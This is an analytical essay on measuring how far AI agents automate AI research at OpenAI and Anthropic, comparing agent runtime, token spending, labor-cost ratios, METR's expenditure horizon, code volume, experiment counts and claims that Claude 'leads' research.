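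OpenAI's own figures are consistent with this. In October its agents succeeded unaided on slightly less than half of tasks in the two-to-four-hour band. That corresponds to a time horizon of about three hours, a quarter of the 12 hours METR had measured for an older model eight months earlier. Using the 12-hour horizon in the conversion formula would count each attempt at a 12-hour task as six human hours, about three to four times what OpenAI's data support.

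Several things could explain the difference. METR's original tasks come with clear instructions and a definite end, while a researcher's request may leave much of the problem unstated. OpenAI's unassisted rate excludes any task in which a person stepped in, however briefly. METR timed people on many of its tasks, whereas OpenAI's classifier estimated the human time. All three probably contribute, but nobody has published the data that would show how much each one matters.

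Even careful human times are less certain than they look. In METR's original analysis, the time for each task is the average of the successful human attempts, treated as exact. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with the uncertainty included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons changed more. Accounting for failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual spread between one person and another raised or lowered them by a factor of 2.3. The same error would turn the 68 human hours in the example of half-hour attempts into anything from 30 to 157.

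The time a task takes a human is also an imperfect measure of its difficulty for an AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that difficulty for a model rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. It found that difficulty hardly changes between tasks that take humans about two minutes and tasks that take half an hour. A model that can do a three-minute task is therefore close to doing a thirty-minute one, but going from thirty minutes to five hours, also a tenfold increase, is much harder.

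A model has about the same chance of success on a two-minute task as on a half-hour task, but in the conversion, success on the half-hour task counts for fifteen times as many human hours. A team could therefore replace much more human work with the same agents by bundling small requests into larger ones.

### What the Codex engineers would have needed by hand

Epoch AI approached the question by studying finished work in the public Codex repository, where anyone can see each accepted pull request (a proposed set of changes to the code). It examined 7,524 accepted pull requests from April 2025 to June 2026 and focused on 41 core contributors with permission to change the code directly.

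Three AI models, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, estimated how long each change would have taken one experienced engineer who knew the code and worked without AI. The prompt limited the estimates to hands-on work, excluding meetings and waiting for reviews, and included a warning that a 60-line change to subtle logic can take longer than a 500-line renaming. Epoch used the middle estimate of the three, divided it equally among the days the actual engineer had worked on the change, and added up each person's hours for each day. It calls the result a contributor-day.

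| Quarter | Contributor-days | 12 hours or more | 24 hours or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2025 (partial) | 101 | 14.9% | 2.0% |
| Q3 2025 | 422 | 7.1% | 0.7% |
| Q4 2025 | 578 | 7.3% | 1.0% |
| Q1 2026 | 913 | 18.0% | 5.1% |
| Q2 2026 (partial) | 844 | 25.1% | 8.2% |

No unaided engineer can do 24 hours of hands-on work in a day, so the last column is a striking sign of help from AI. Epoch's headline comparison, 8% in the second quarter of 2026 against 2% a year earlier, is weak because the 2% represents only two of 101 contributor-days. The comparison with late 2025 is more reliable and shows a larger increase, eightfold in two quarters.

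The trend in these estimates is more reliable than their level. The three models ranked the changes by size in nearly the same order, but on the median pull request the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest. If the true times were double the estimates, 25% of the latest contributor-days would exceed 24 hours, rather than 8%. In a sample of 20 pull requests, Epoch found that letting the models reason for longer changed the median estimate by only 10%, and that giving them tools and the full code did not change it further. This suggests that the estimates are consistent, but they could still be consistently wrong. Researchers at METR had found that models' estimates based on full transcripts of agents' work were within a factor of two to three of human estimates. Epoch's models saw only the changes and their descriptions, and Epoch does not claim that METR's result applies to its own method.

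The date on which work is recorded can also inflate a day's total. An engineer who works on a change for four days but records it all on the fourth gets every hour credited to that day. This could produce a few 24-hour days without any AI, although there is no obvious reason for it to have become eight times as common since 2025.

Epoch calls its figures an upper bound on the time saved. Without AI, the engineers would have built less, or something simpler, rather than writing the same code by hand. The estimates also exceed the saving because the engineers were working on those days too. If somebody spends eight hours producing what would have taken 24, the saving is at most 16. The bound assumes that the models' estimates are about right, and it covers only work that ended up in the public repository.

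These engineers build a coding agent for a living and are presumably good at using one. Yet on three quarters of their contributor-days in the spring of 2026, the accepted work would have taken less than 12 hours by hand. If agents had been adding three days of output to a typical day, the figures would have been much higher. The comparison with OpenAI's 3.1 is loose, because Epoch's data stop in mid-June, just as agent runtime in the research organization was overtaking human labor, and because a lot of research never becomes a pull request.

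### Work that nobody would have done by hand

The human-time estimate would also overstate the value of some agent work even if it were measured accurately. In its business essay, under the heading "More work becomes worth doing", OpenAI argues that capable models let a business "fix a process that once demanded too much specialist time". That is a good reason to buy agents, but the work should not be valued at the hours a specialist would have needed, because the business had already decided that fixing the process was not worth those hours.

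Suppose a researcher wants a tool for browsing old experiments. Building it by hand would take 20 hours, and she would never spend more than three on it. An agent builds it after half an hour of her attention. The formula counts 19.5 human hours as replaced, but the agent replaced none, because she would have gone without the tool. She gained a tool worth three hours of her time for half an hour's effort.

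Most researchers' requests will include both tasks they would have done anyway and tasks they would not. For example, a researcher might have ten possible tasks that would each take her five hours by hand. The least useful is worth one hour of her time, the next two, and so on up to ten. Without agents, she does only the five tasks worth more than five hours. With agents that always succeed and take half an hour of her time per task, she does all ten.

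The ten tasks have a human-time estimate of 50 hours, and subtracting her five hours of supervision leaves 45. Her actual gain is 35 hours. She saves 4.5 hours on each of the five tasks she would have done anyway, or 22.5 in total. The five new tasks are worth 15 hours to her and take 2.5 hours to supervise, for a gain of 12.5. The formula therefore overstates her gain by more than a quarter.

The overstatement grows as agents take less time and money to use, because people start giving them tasks they care about less. A researcher who can get any plot in two minutes will ask for a lot of plots. This is sensible, and some of those plots will turn out to matter, but if an organization adds up the human-time estimates for all of them, the total will include a large amount of labor it never intended to pay for.

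Human hours can understate an agent's contribution when speed matters. If a training run stalls at two in the morning and an agent finds the cause, it may have done work that would take a researcher only twenty minutes. But the researcher would not have started until eight, after the chips had been idle for six hours.

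## The same activity measured in tokens and money

OpenAI also reports its researchers' use of agents in dollars. It values the tokens that the agents process at the API price, the public price per token for outside customers.

Prices differ between models, and companies usually charge more for the tokens a model writes (output) than for those it reads (input). The value of a day's use is therefore a sum:

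dollar value = sum over models of (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price)

Suppose an agent reads 10 million tokens and writes 200,000 while fixing a bug, at $2 per million input tokens and $12 per million output tokens. The reading comes to $20 and the writing to $2.40. Agents read far more than they write because they typically go back over the instructions, the code and their own earlier steps each time they act. (Providers often give a discount on text the model has just read, which makes the bill smaller.)

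Peter Steinberger, who created the open-source agent OpenClaw and joined OpenAI in February 2026, has published his team's bill for running AI agents. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenClaw creator burned through $1.3 million in OpenAI API tokens*, the team of three ran about 100 Codex agents, which processed 603 billion tokens in 30 days for $1,305,088.81. OpenAI covers the cost, which works out to about $2.16 per million tokens. The agents made 7.6 million requests, with an average of 79,000 tokens each, about as much text as a short novel.

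### From $600 to $2,400 a day

By mid-August, the median member of OpenAI's research organization was using more than $600 worth of tokens a day, and the researcher at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000 worth. In July, the median was $162, according to 凤凰网's *一天烧7000美元！OpenAI研究员疯狂用AI写代码* (2026), a Chinese news report on the September post. For October, The Rundown AI reports a median of $2,400, and Udinmwen reports that top researchers used up to $23,000 a day.

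The $23,000 figure is more likely to be the new 90th percentile than a maximum, despite the words "up to". The median had quadrupled, so it would be odd if the heaviest user in October used only 3.3 times as much as the 90th percentile two months earlier.

Emberson arrived at a doubling time of roughly a month by using breakpoint fits. When spending doubles at a steady rate, its logarithm rises in a straight line. A breakpoint fit lets the line bend. It finds the date at which two lines with different slopes match the data best, and the slope of the later line gives the recent growth rate:

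log₂(daily dollars) = a + b × months since the bend

If b is 1, spending doubles every month. If b is 0.5, it doubles every two months.

The method suits a series that grew slowly and then took off, but the later line may rest on very little data. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* dates the estimate to 5 October, six weeks before OpenAI published its October figures. The fit therefore probably relied on the chart in the September post, where the steep climb began only in late July. A few weeks of data are not enough to distinguish steady growth from a single jump. If everyone switched to a better and more expensive model within three weeks, spending would rise sharply and then level off, but a line fitted through the jump would still suggest rapid doubling. The rise from $162 to $600 in about a month was faster than the fitted rate, as one would expect if a jump contributed.

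The October median is a useful test because Emberson could not have known it. Doubling $600 twice gives $2,400, the October figure. The match is impressive, but "more than $600" is an imprecise starting point, and the two figures don't show how spending rose between them. Spending could have jumped again after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September, instead of rising steadily.

Monthly doubling cannot continue for long. It multiplies spending by 4,096 in a year, which would raise the median researcher's daily spending from $2,400 to almost $10 million. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity of the world's AI chips to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year. If OpenAI's own capacity grew at that rate, and its researchers' agents used 1% of it in October, monthly doubling would bring them to 100% about eight months later.

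### How a few people can supply most of the total

The 90th percentile in August was nearly 12 times the median, so a small group must account for a large part of the spending. OpenAI's September post does not give an average, but the two percentiles set a minimum for it. Out of every 100 researchers, ten used at least $7,000 each and the next forty at least $600 each. Even if the other fifty used nothing, the average would be $940, more than 50% above the median.

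The true average was probably much higher. Quantities like income, where a few people have far more than the rest, often roughly follow a log-normal distribution, meaning that their logarithms form a bell curve. If the August spending did too, its spread and mean would be:

σ = ln(7,000 ÷ 600) ÷ 1.28 ≈ 1.92

mean = 600 × exp(σ² ÷ 2) ≈ $3,800

The top tenth of researchers would then account for about three quarters of the spending. The same calculation for October, with $23,000 as the 90th percentile, gives a mean of about $11,400, with the top tenth accounting for a little over two thirds of the spending. These estimates are rough because real spending may not follow the curve at its upper end, where most of the money is.

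Runtime may be less concentrated than spending, since heavy users may also choose more expensive models. But if differences in spending even partly reflect differences in hours, few researchers are close to the average of 3.1 agent-workdays. In the invented example below, two teams of ten people have the same ratio.

| Agent-workdays per day | Even team | Concentrated team |
|---|---|---|
| Heaviest user | 3.1 | 22 |
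| Each of the other nine | 3.1 | 1 |
| Team total | 31 | 31 |
| Team ratio | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| Median person | 3.1 | 1 |
| Team ratio when the heaviest user is on leave | 3.1 | 1 |

The heaviest user in the concentrated team has about seven agents running around the clock. When that person goes on leave and starts no agents, the team's ratio falls by two thirds, while the even team's ratio stays the same.

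The concentrated team's future use of agents is hard to predict. If the heaviest user just learned to use agents sooner than everyone else, the others may catch up, and the ratio could rise to 22 without better models. If that person has an unusual job, such as checking thousands of transcripts, the others may never need that many agents. OpenAI's researchers probably include both kinds of heavy user.

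By October, running several agents at once had spread beyond a tenth of the staff. The Rundown AI reports that more than two thirds of researchers averaged a daily peak of at least four simultaneous agents, though a brief peak doesn't necessarily mean many hours of agent use.

### What the tokens went on

Epoch AI modeled its classification of AI research on O*NET, the American system for describing the tasks that make up each occupation. Each of the six phases covers more than its name might suggest:

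| Phase | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Decide | What to work on, what to continue, where to put resources |
| Design | Research ideas and engineering specifications |
| Build | Code and datasets |
| Run | Training and evaluation runs, hardware, serving models |
| Analyze | Experiments, models, deployment, outside work |
| Communicate | Findings, feedback, status, decisions |

In OpenAI's token data, code accounted for the most tokens in January, technical help and monitoring then grew, and high-level planning stayed minimal. An agent that watches a training run for an hour may read a huge log and write only one line reporting that nothing is wrong. Monitoring could therefore take up a larger share of runtime than of output. If so, its growth would have raised the agent-workday ratio more than one would infer from the token counts.

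Planning also involves little writing. A recommendation to drop one experiment and scale up another might take 200 tokens and redirect a month of work, so a small share of tokens does not show that agents have little influence on decisions. Still, the token counts fit OpenAI's account that people set research priorities. If agents did much of the planning, they would probably produce at least some long documents comparing options.

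Some evidence from outside the token data supports the growth in technical help. New daily posts in one of OpenAI's main internal channels where researchers ask other teams for help have fallen by more than half since January, according to 凤凰网, and OpenAI knows of no other channel run by people to which the questions have moved. Researchers are probably asking agents instead, though better documentation or more reliable infrastructure would also reduce the number of questions.

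### Hours or dollars

Hours and dollars both measure activity, but they respond differently to changes in how people use agents.

| Change | Agent-hours | Dollars at API prices |
|---|---|---|
| An agent waits an hour for a training run | Rise, if waiting counts | Almost no change |
| A task moves to a model that costs ten times as much per token | No change, if it takes as long | Rise tenfold, if it uses as many tokens |
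| A model processes the same tokens twice as fast | Fall by up to half | No change |
| OpenAI halves its API prices | No change | Fall by half |
| An agent goes around in circles all night | Rise | Rise |

Measuring in dollars avoids some of the worst problems with runtime. An agent that does nothing for six hours costs almost nothing, and a slow server does not increase the bill. Dollars also give more weight to larger models. An hour that a cheap model spends sorting error messages adds as much runtime as an hour that OpenAI's best model spends designing an experiment, but it costs far less. Price is at least a rough guide to the quality of the work, since customers would not pay more for a model that is no better.

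The price of an agent-workday varies widely. If Steinberger's 100 agents ran without stopping, an agent-workday cost him about $145, and 3.1 of them would have cost $450. By the lowest estimate above, OpenAI's researchers each used an average of $940 worth of tokens a day in August, or about $300 per agent-workday. They may have used more expensive models, or their agents may have spent less time waiting. If Steinberger's agents sometimes stopped, he paid more than $145 per agent-workday and the gap is smaller.

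The average agent-hour at OpenAI also seems to have become more expensive between August and October. The median researcher's spending rose fourfold, while average runtime rose by a factor of 1.8, or 2.6 if the October figure covers calendar days. If total spending grew as fast as the median, an agent-hour cost about 1.5 to 2.2 times as much in October as in August. More of the work may have moved to the newest model, but agents could also have processed more text per hour, so the increase does not show that each hour became more useful.

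OpenAI sets its own API prices, so it could double its researchers' measured spending by doubling what it charges customers. It also uses models before it sells them. If Willison (2026) is right that the summer's jump came from early access to what became GPT-6 Astra, much of the August total came from a model that had no public price at the time. The September post does not give the price OpenAI used for such models. If OpenAI used an older model's price and the new model cost more, the total would have been too low.

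The API price also differs from what the tokens cost OpenAI, because it includes whatever margin the company earns. Fortune (2026) wrote that the median researcher was "burning more than $600 a day in computing costs", which treats a price for customers as a company expense. If running the models cost 40% of the price, for example, the $600 would represent $240 of expense. The Rundown AI points out that the published figures do not include the internal cost.

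The higher number may be the better one when chips are scarce. If OpenAI could sell every token it produces, a researcher who uses $600 of tokens costs the company $600 in lost sales, whatever the electricity and chips cost. The lost sales presumably vary by the hour and fall to zero when the chips would otherwise be idle, so an agent that runs at three in the morning may not displace any customers.

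Even customers do not always pay the API price. OpenAI has let OpenClaw's users run agents through a $23-a-month subscription, according to The Next Web's *OpenClaw creator’s $1.3 million monthly OpenAI bill reveals the real cost*. Anthropic blocked its subscribers from doing the same with OpenClaw and similar tools because it concluded that a flat rate could not sustain agents that make thousands of requests a day.

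Falling prices make spending a poor way to compare agent use over time. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, found that the cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, compare this to the price of a new car falling from $50,000 to $296 in two years. At that rate, if a researcher's agents kept doing the same work to the same standard, spending on them would fall from $600 to $318 a day in three months. On a chart of spending, agent use would appear to collapse even though it hadn't changed.

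Adjusting for the fall in prices would make OpenAI's growth look even faster. Prices that fall by 47% a quarter fall by about 34% in two months, so a fourfold rise in dollars would buy about six times as much performance at a fixed standard. But the 13-fold fall applies to someone who always picks the cheapest model that can reach an old score. OpenAI's researchers probably use the newest models for a lot of their work, and the price of the best model available may not fall at all, so six is better treated as an upper estimate.

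Neither dollars nor hours distinguish wasted work from useful work. Earlier in 2026, some companies ranked employees by how much AI they used, which led to "tokenmaxxing", using as many tokens as possible with little regard for the results. 凤凰网 reports that by the summer, more and more companies were finding that the gains might not justify the bills. There is no evidence that OpenAI's researchers were competing in this way, but they do not pay for their own tokens, so they have little reason to stop an agent that is probably stuck.

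### Agent costs and labor costs

The November post from OpenAI sets agent usage beside the cost of human labor. Such a comparison has an advantage over the agent-workday ratio, because agent use and human labor are both in dollars and nobody has to assume that an hour of one corresponds to an hour of the other. In its simplest form, the ratio is:

labor-cost ratio = value of agents' tokens ÷ cost of human labor

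The ratio of spending on agents to spending on human work equals the agent-workday ratio multiplied by the price of an agent-workday and divided by the cost of a human workday. With 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday, spending on the two would be equal if a human workday cost 3.1 times as much as an agent-workday.

The table below applies the formula to the median researcher's spending, using invented labor costs and 250 workdays a year.

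| Annual cost of a researcher | Cost per workday | Ratio in August ($600) | Ratio in October ($2,400) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300,000 | $1,200 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| $500,000 | $2,000 | 0.30 | 1.20 |
| $1,000,000 | $4,000 | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| $2,000,000 | $8,000 | 0.08 | 0.30 |

The ratio of agent spending to labor cost depends heavily on what a researcher costs. At AI companies, much of that cost may be in shares, whose value can change sharply within a year. If the share price doubles, the ratio falls even if researchers use agents as before. The ratio for the whole organization would also be well above the median researcher's, because the heaviest users account for so much of the spending. With the log-normal estimate of $3,800 and a labor cost of $4,000 a day, the organization's ratio for August would be 0.95, compared with 0.15 for the median researcher.

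A ratio of 1 would mean that the agents' tokens were worth as much at API prices as the researchers' pay, not that agents did half the research. There is still an economic argument for taking the ratio seriously. A company trying to get the most research for its money should keep buying agent time until another dollar spent on agents brings no more research than another dollar spent on people. If it chooses to spend as much on agents as on salaries, it must think the agents' work is worth that much.

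The argument works only if somebody weighs the cost. An outside company has to, because it pays API prices. OpenAI's managers face a lower price, since running the models costs the company less than it charges, and individual researchers may face no price at all. The ratio is better evidence of how much agents are worth if OpenAI gives its teams a limited budget and lets them choose between tokens, experiments and new staff.

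In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose a related measure, the capital share of spending on AI research and development. This is the part that goes to machines and other capital rather than to labor. If agents were the only capital, a labor-cost ratio of r would correspond to a capital share of r ÷ (1 + r), so a ratio of 1 would mean a share of 50%.

AI companies also spend heavily on the chips that run experiments and train models. Suppose a lab spends $100 million on researchers, $400 million on computing for training and experiments, and $10 million on agents. Its labor-cost ratio is 0.1 and its capital share is 80%. If spending on agents rises tenfold, the ratio rises to 1.0, but the capital share only reaches 83%. If the lab instead doubled its spending on computing for training and experiments, the capital share would rise to 89% without any increase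 in automation.

The capital share is thus a poor way to detect the early growth of agents. It becomes more informative if agents start to replace researchers, since spending on labor would then fall while spending on computing continued to rise. It is also based on the company's actual spending, which accountants can check, rather than on list prices. Chan and colleagues consider it fairly easy for companies to track and a promising candidate for confidential reporting to governments, perhaps as industry-wide totals. They recommend using it with other measures, since none tracks automation perfectly.

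### METR's expenditure horizon

Spending figures alone don't show whether a lab's money would have produced more progress if spent on people. In July 2026, METR proposed testing this by giving agents a problem that people have already worked on and comparing how much improvement each achieves for the same money. The agent's expenditure horizon is the budget at which the two achieve the same improvement. Agents achieve more than people on smaller budgets and less on larger ones. The budget includes computing for experiments as well as tokens or wages.

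METR tried the method on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set standard as quickly as possible. It interviewed two prolific contributors, whose answers implied that each further 1% improvement takes about 16 hours of work. At $150 an hour, that comes to $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500. A language model's estimates of the effort behind past contributions gave a roughly similar result.

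The invented figures below show how a horizon works when people need $2,500 for each 1%.

| Money spent | Agent's improvement | People's improvement for the same money | Saving from using the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | 0.8% | 0.2% | $1,500 |
| $1,500 | 1.1% | 0.6% | $1,250 |
| $3,000 | 1.2% | 1.2% | $0 |
| $10,000 | 1.3% | 4.0% | −$6,750 |

This agent has an expenditure horizon of $3,000. It finds the easy improvements quickly and then makes little progress, while people continue to find new ones. Of the budgets in the table, $500 saves the most, because the agent achieves what would have cost $2,000 in human labor. The lab should therefore spend $500 on the agent, not the full $3,000, and then go back to paying people. METR likewise notes that the savings can be much smaller than the horizon.

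In the actual test, METR ran six long attempts, starting from the March 2026 record, a training time of 85.56 seconds. After spending more than $10,000, it estimated horizons of between zero and $3,000. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but when METR retested their final versions, the gains turned out to be noise. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real improvements. Even for the best models, METR thought the contest's maintainer would accept only about 70% of the contributions.

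Experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most attempts, partly because METR gave the agents continuous access to four servers of high-end chips, which the agents probably used inefficiently. A $3,000 horizon might therefore include only $300 to $900 of tokens, about what OpenAI's median researcher used in a day in August. OpenAI's dollar figures for agents cover inference but not the experiments the agents start, so they could greatly understate the cost of research by agents.

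The results do not show that OpenAI was wasting its money. METR measured agents working alone, while OpenAI's researchers choose the problems, redirect the agents and take over when they get stuck. A person and an agent together may do much better than either alone, though METR cites evidence that people can do worse with AI help than without it. By August, OpenAI's researchers also had newer models than the ones METR tested. But the NanoGPT contest has a clear score that a computer can check in minutes, which is unusual in research and probably favors the agents.

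The horizon could also be too high or too low for reasons unrelated to research ability. If earlier agents had found the easy improvements, a new agent would have less to find. If a company had trained its model on the contest, the model might do well at first and then stop improving. OpenAI and Anthropic have not said whether they train on NanoGPT. An error in the estimate of human costs would also shift every horizon, but METR expects the ranking of the models to stay the same.

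At some point, agents may stop falling behind as budgets grow. The two curves would then never cross, so there would be no horizon to report. METR says that if this happened across all the research that goes into leading models, many definitions would count it as automated AI research. A lab could then measure agents as METR measured people, by how many dollars they need for each further 1%.

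## Counting code, experiments and the share of work that AI leads

AI companies count some of what their research organizations produce, such as code and experiments, as well as the resources their agents use. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also estimates how much of its research Claude leads. These measures are closer to research progress than agents' runtime is, but agents can inflate most of them.

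### Code per person

Code per researcher at OpenAI had reached about seven times its earlier average by July 2026, and 7.45 times by October. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a post on the company's progress toward recursive self-improvement, reports a similar increase, with the typical engineer merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Merging code means adding it to the company's shared codebase, normally after a review.

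Anthropic's post compares 2026 with 2024 in the body but with 2021–2025 in the introduction. Kwa (2026), in a note for METR, gives the baseline as 2021–2024. Code per engineer was flat from 2021 to 2024, so the two baselines that end in 2024 are equivalent. Including 2025 raises the baseline, because output had started to climb by then. If engineers merged twice as much code in 2025 as in each of the previous four years, the five-year average would be 1.2 times the 2021–2024 level, and output eight times that level would be only 6.7 times the average.

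OpenAI's multiple depends on its baseline in the same way. If the "earlier average" includes months when researchers were already using coding agents, the multiple over work without agents is larger than 7.45. OpenAI's November post has a section on lines of code changed, which could include deletions, while Anthropic counts lines merged. OpenAI's "researchers" also include project managers, while Anthropic's figure is for engineers. Anthropic's 8 and OpenAI's 7.45 therefore don't show that Anthropic is slightly ahead.

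The change in OpenAI's own figure for code per researcher is more informative. Between July and October, the median researcher's daily spending on agents rose almost fifteenfold, from $162 to $2,400, while code per researcher rose by about 6% (or at most 15%, if "about seven" could mean 6.5). If OpenAI counted code the same way both times, the extra agent use produced very little extra code.

This doesn't mean that OpenAI wasted the money, because agents were doing more monitoring and troubleshooting, which produce little code, and newer models may need fewer lines for the same job. Reviewers may also have been unable to read code any faster. But output grew far less than the growth in agent use would suggest.

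### Longer code and easier code

Anthropic warns that its eightfold figure is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

Suppose an engineer needs 40 lines for a function that loads training data. An agent might write 120, with a comment on every step, checks for errors that cannot occur, and several tests that check much the same thing. The line count triples, but the function still loads the same data. The extra lines may even slow later work, since somebody has to read them before changing anything.

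Routine code changes also inflate the count. Renaming a variable across a large codebase can change thousands of lines, while fixing a serious mistake in how a model learns may change only one. As agents make routine changes easier, people will make more of them. Anthropic reports that its staff use Claude to build exploratory tools and do cleanup they had long put off.

Some of that cleanup is valuable. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand in Anthropic's API, the interface through which other software uses its models. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. If the average fix was ten lines long, the project added about 8,000 lines. Measured by line count, that is the same as 8,000 lines of repetitive tests, which an agent can write in an afternoon.

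Rewritten code also counts as output. If one agent writes 500 faulty lines and another replaces them with 500 better ones, the total is 1,000. Many of Anthropic's staff thought that Claude's code was worse than their colleagues' in late 2025 and about as good by the spring of 2026, so some of the code they merged in 2026 may have replaced weak code from a few months before.

A simple formula separates some of these effects:

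growth in code = growth in the number of changes × growth in lines per change

If Claude uses twice as many lines as a person for the same change, an eightfold rise in lines of code means Anthropic's engineers made four times as many changes. If nobody would have made half of those changes by hand, the remaining work has only doubled. Both adjustments are hypothetical, but not extreme. Kwa tries to infer the gain in researchers' output from the eightfold figure, which requires assuming that each line is as good and as concise as before.

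Some evidence suggests that code and finished software can grow at very different rates. *Where is the acceleration of science?* (2026) discusses a study in which AI use raised lines of code more than tenfold but had a much smaller effect on the number of releases on GitHub, a site where developers share software. A release is a version made available for others to use, so it is closer to a finished product than a line of code is, though it may be only a small update.

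METR also considers code output hard to translate into research productivity. It attributes the eightfold increase to Mythos Preview, Anthropic's best model in April 2026. This overstates that model's effect, because output per engineer had been rising since 2025, when Anthropic's staff were using earlier models.

Estimating the human time behind each change, as Epoch AI did for the Codex repository, avoids some of these problems, since a long but trivial change should get a low estimate. Epoch AI also removed six of its 7,524 pull requests because they brought in code that people had written elsewhere or that it had already counted. Removing them did not change the trend, but in a raw count of lines, importing one large project could outweigh months of ordinary work.

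### The share of code that AI writes

As of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged. The share was in the low single digits before Anthropic released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 describes the share as a "large majority", according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

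The 80% in The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* is a share of all the code that Anthropic merges. That presumably includes code for its website and other products as well as the software that trains Claude, though the headline makes it sound as if the model is writing itself.

If Claude writes 80% of merged code and each engineer merges eight times as much as before, engineers must also be writing more code themselves. Suppose an engineer used to merge 100 lines a day and now merges 800. If Claude writes 640 of them, the engineer writes the other 160, up from 100. It seems unlikely that Anthropic's engineers are writing more code by hand. Claude's true share may be well above 80% (at 87.5%, the engineer would still write 100 lines), or some of the code credited to people may have come from AI tools that left no record. Either way, the engineers could have kept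 writing the same amount of code while Claude's share rose from almost nothing to more than four fifths.

AI can therefore write a large share of the code while raising productivity only modestly. Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of the code, because AI lets people "cheaply generate lots of very low value code". For example, if a team writes 100 lines by hand and an agent adds 900 lines of plotting scripts, AI has written 90% of the code without advancing the team's main project.

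Counting only merged code should exclude many scripts of that kind, but how many depends on how strict the reviewers are. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes before they merge. It may well improve the code, since Anthropic found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. If it also makes merging quicker or easier, the amount of merged code could rise even if people and agents write the same code as before.

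The share will also become less informative as it approaches 100%. When it rises from 95% to 99%, the number of lines AI writes for each line a person writes grows about fivefold, from 19 to 99, but the share grows by only four percentage points.

### Experiments

The number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI rose during 2026 and in August reached its highest level since the company began tracking it in January 2025. The rise went along with greater use of Codex. OpenAI notes that its computing power had also grown significantly since 2025, which could have raised the number of experiments without any help from agents:

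experiments per experimenter = computing power per experimenter ÷ computing power per experiment

An experimenter with 1,000 chip-hours a week could run ten experiments that use 100 each. With twice as many chip-hours, the experimenter could run twenty. Halving the size of each experiment would also allow twenty, even if the smaller experiments were less informative. To work out what agents contributed, you would need to know at least how much computing power each experimenter had and how much each experiment used.

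Agents probably did contribute something, because setting up an experiment takes time, and a researcher who has spare chips but no time can now ask an agent to do it. But agents also make it easy to run experiments from which researchers learn very little. A researcher working by hand might try five values for the learning rate, which controls how much a model changes at each step of training, while an agent could try fifty. If each run counts as an experiment, the number rises tenfold, but the researcher gets only a slightly better learning rate. A run that crashes immediately and has to start again might count twice.

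The denominator can also mislead. An "active experimenter" is presumably someone who ran at least one experiment during the period. If agents help fifty project managers run their first experiment, the average could fall even though the organization is running more experiments.

The restrictions that OpenAI placed on its Astra model in August may also have affected the record. In the week after 7 August, other models took up about 85% of the chips that Astra-class models lost in the reinforcement learning work OpenAI analyzed, so total chip use hardly changed. If those other models were smaller, the same chips could run more experiments. OpenAI does not suggest this explanation, and the number of experiments was already rising.

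Experiments have one advantage over code as a measure of research. While code that fails usually just needs fixing, a failed experiment can still be useful because the researcher learns not to pursue the idea.

### Questions to colleagues

The fall in requests for help at OpenAI is less direct evidence, but it is harder for agents to inflate, because longer answers or extra subagents do not by themselves reduce how many questions researchers ask their colleagues.

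The count that fell by more than half covers only top-level posts (new questions, not replies). The time colleagues spend helping may therefore have fallen by less than the number of posts. If agents answer the easy questions, the ones left over will be harder. For example, if colleagues went from answering 40 questions a day at ten minutes each (400 minutes) to 18 at 22 minutes each (396 minutes), posts would fall by 55% but the helpers would save almost no time. Researchers who got quick answers from agents would still benefit.

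AI use may also reduce collaboration between colleagues, which the count does not measure. An Anthropic employee described small requests for help as a "gift economy" among colleagues, and wrote that Claude is faster but each request to it is "a lost bid for human collaboration". Researchers who no longer ask each other for help may also hear less about each other's work.

### What it means for Claude to lead research

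In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work, which sounds much closer to automated research. Campbell (2026) covered the figure for Engadget in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much of AI research and development AI itself performs, how well people oversee agents' actions, and how a company allocates its computing power. The 26% figure belongs to the first of these measurements.

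"Leads" could mean several things. In its earlier post on recursive self-improvement, Anthropic says that its new employees carry out tasks somebody else has specified. With experience, they receive a goal and design the approach themselves, and the most senior people decide which problems are worth working on. Anthropic considers Claude good at finding a way to reach a goal, but much weaker at choosing goals.

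The 26% is therefore most plausibly the share of work in which a person sets the goal and Claude decides how to reach it. Anthropic had described choosing research problems as an area of human advantage only months earlier, so it would be surprising if Claude were already choosing a quarter of them.

An Anthropic project shows why the distinction matters. In April 2026, Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% meant that the strong model did only as well as its weak supervisor, and 100% meant that it did as well as it would after training on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in about a week. The agents reached 97% after a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of computing.

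The agents proposed the hypotheses and designed every experiment, while people chose the problem and decided how to score the results. The agents therefore led all of the project or none of it, depending on which of these tasks count as leading it. The method also did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic releases.

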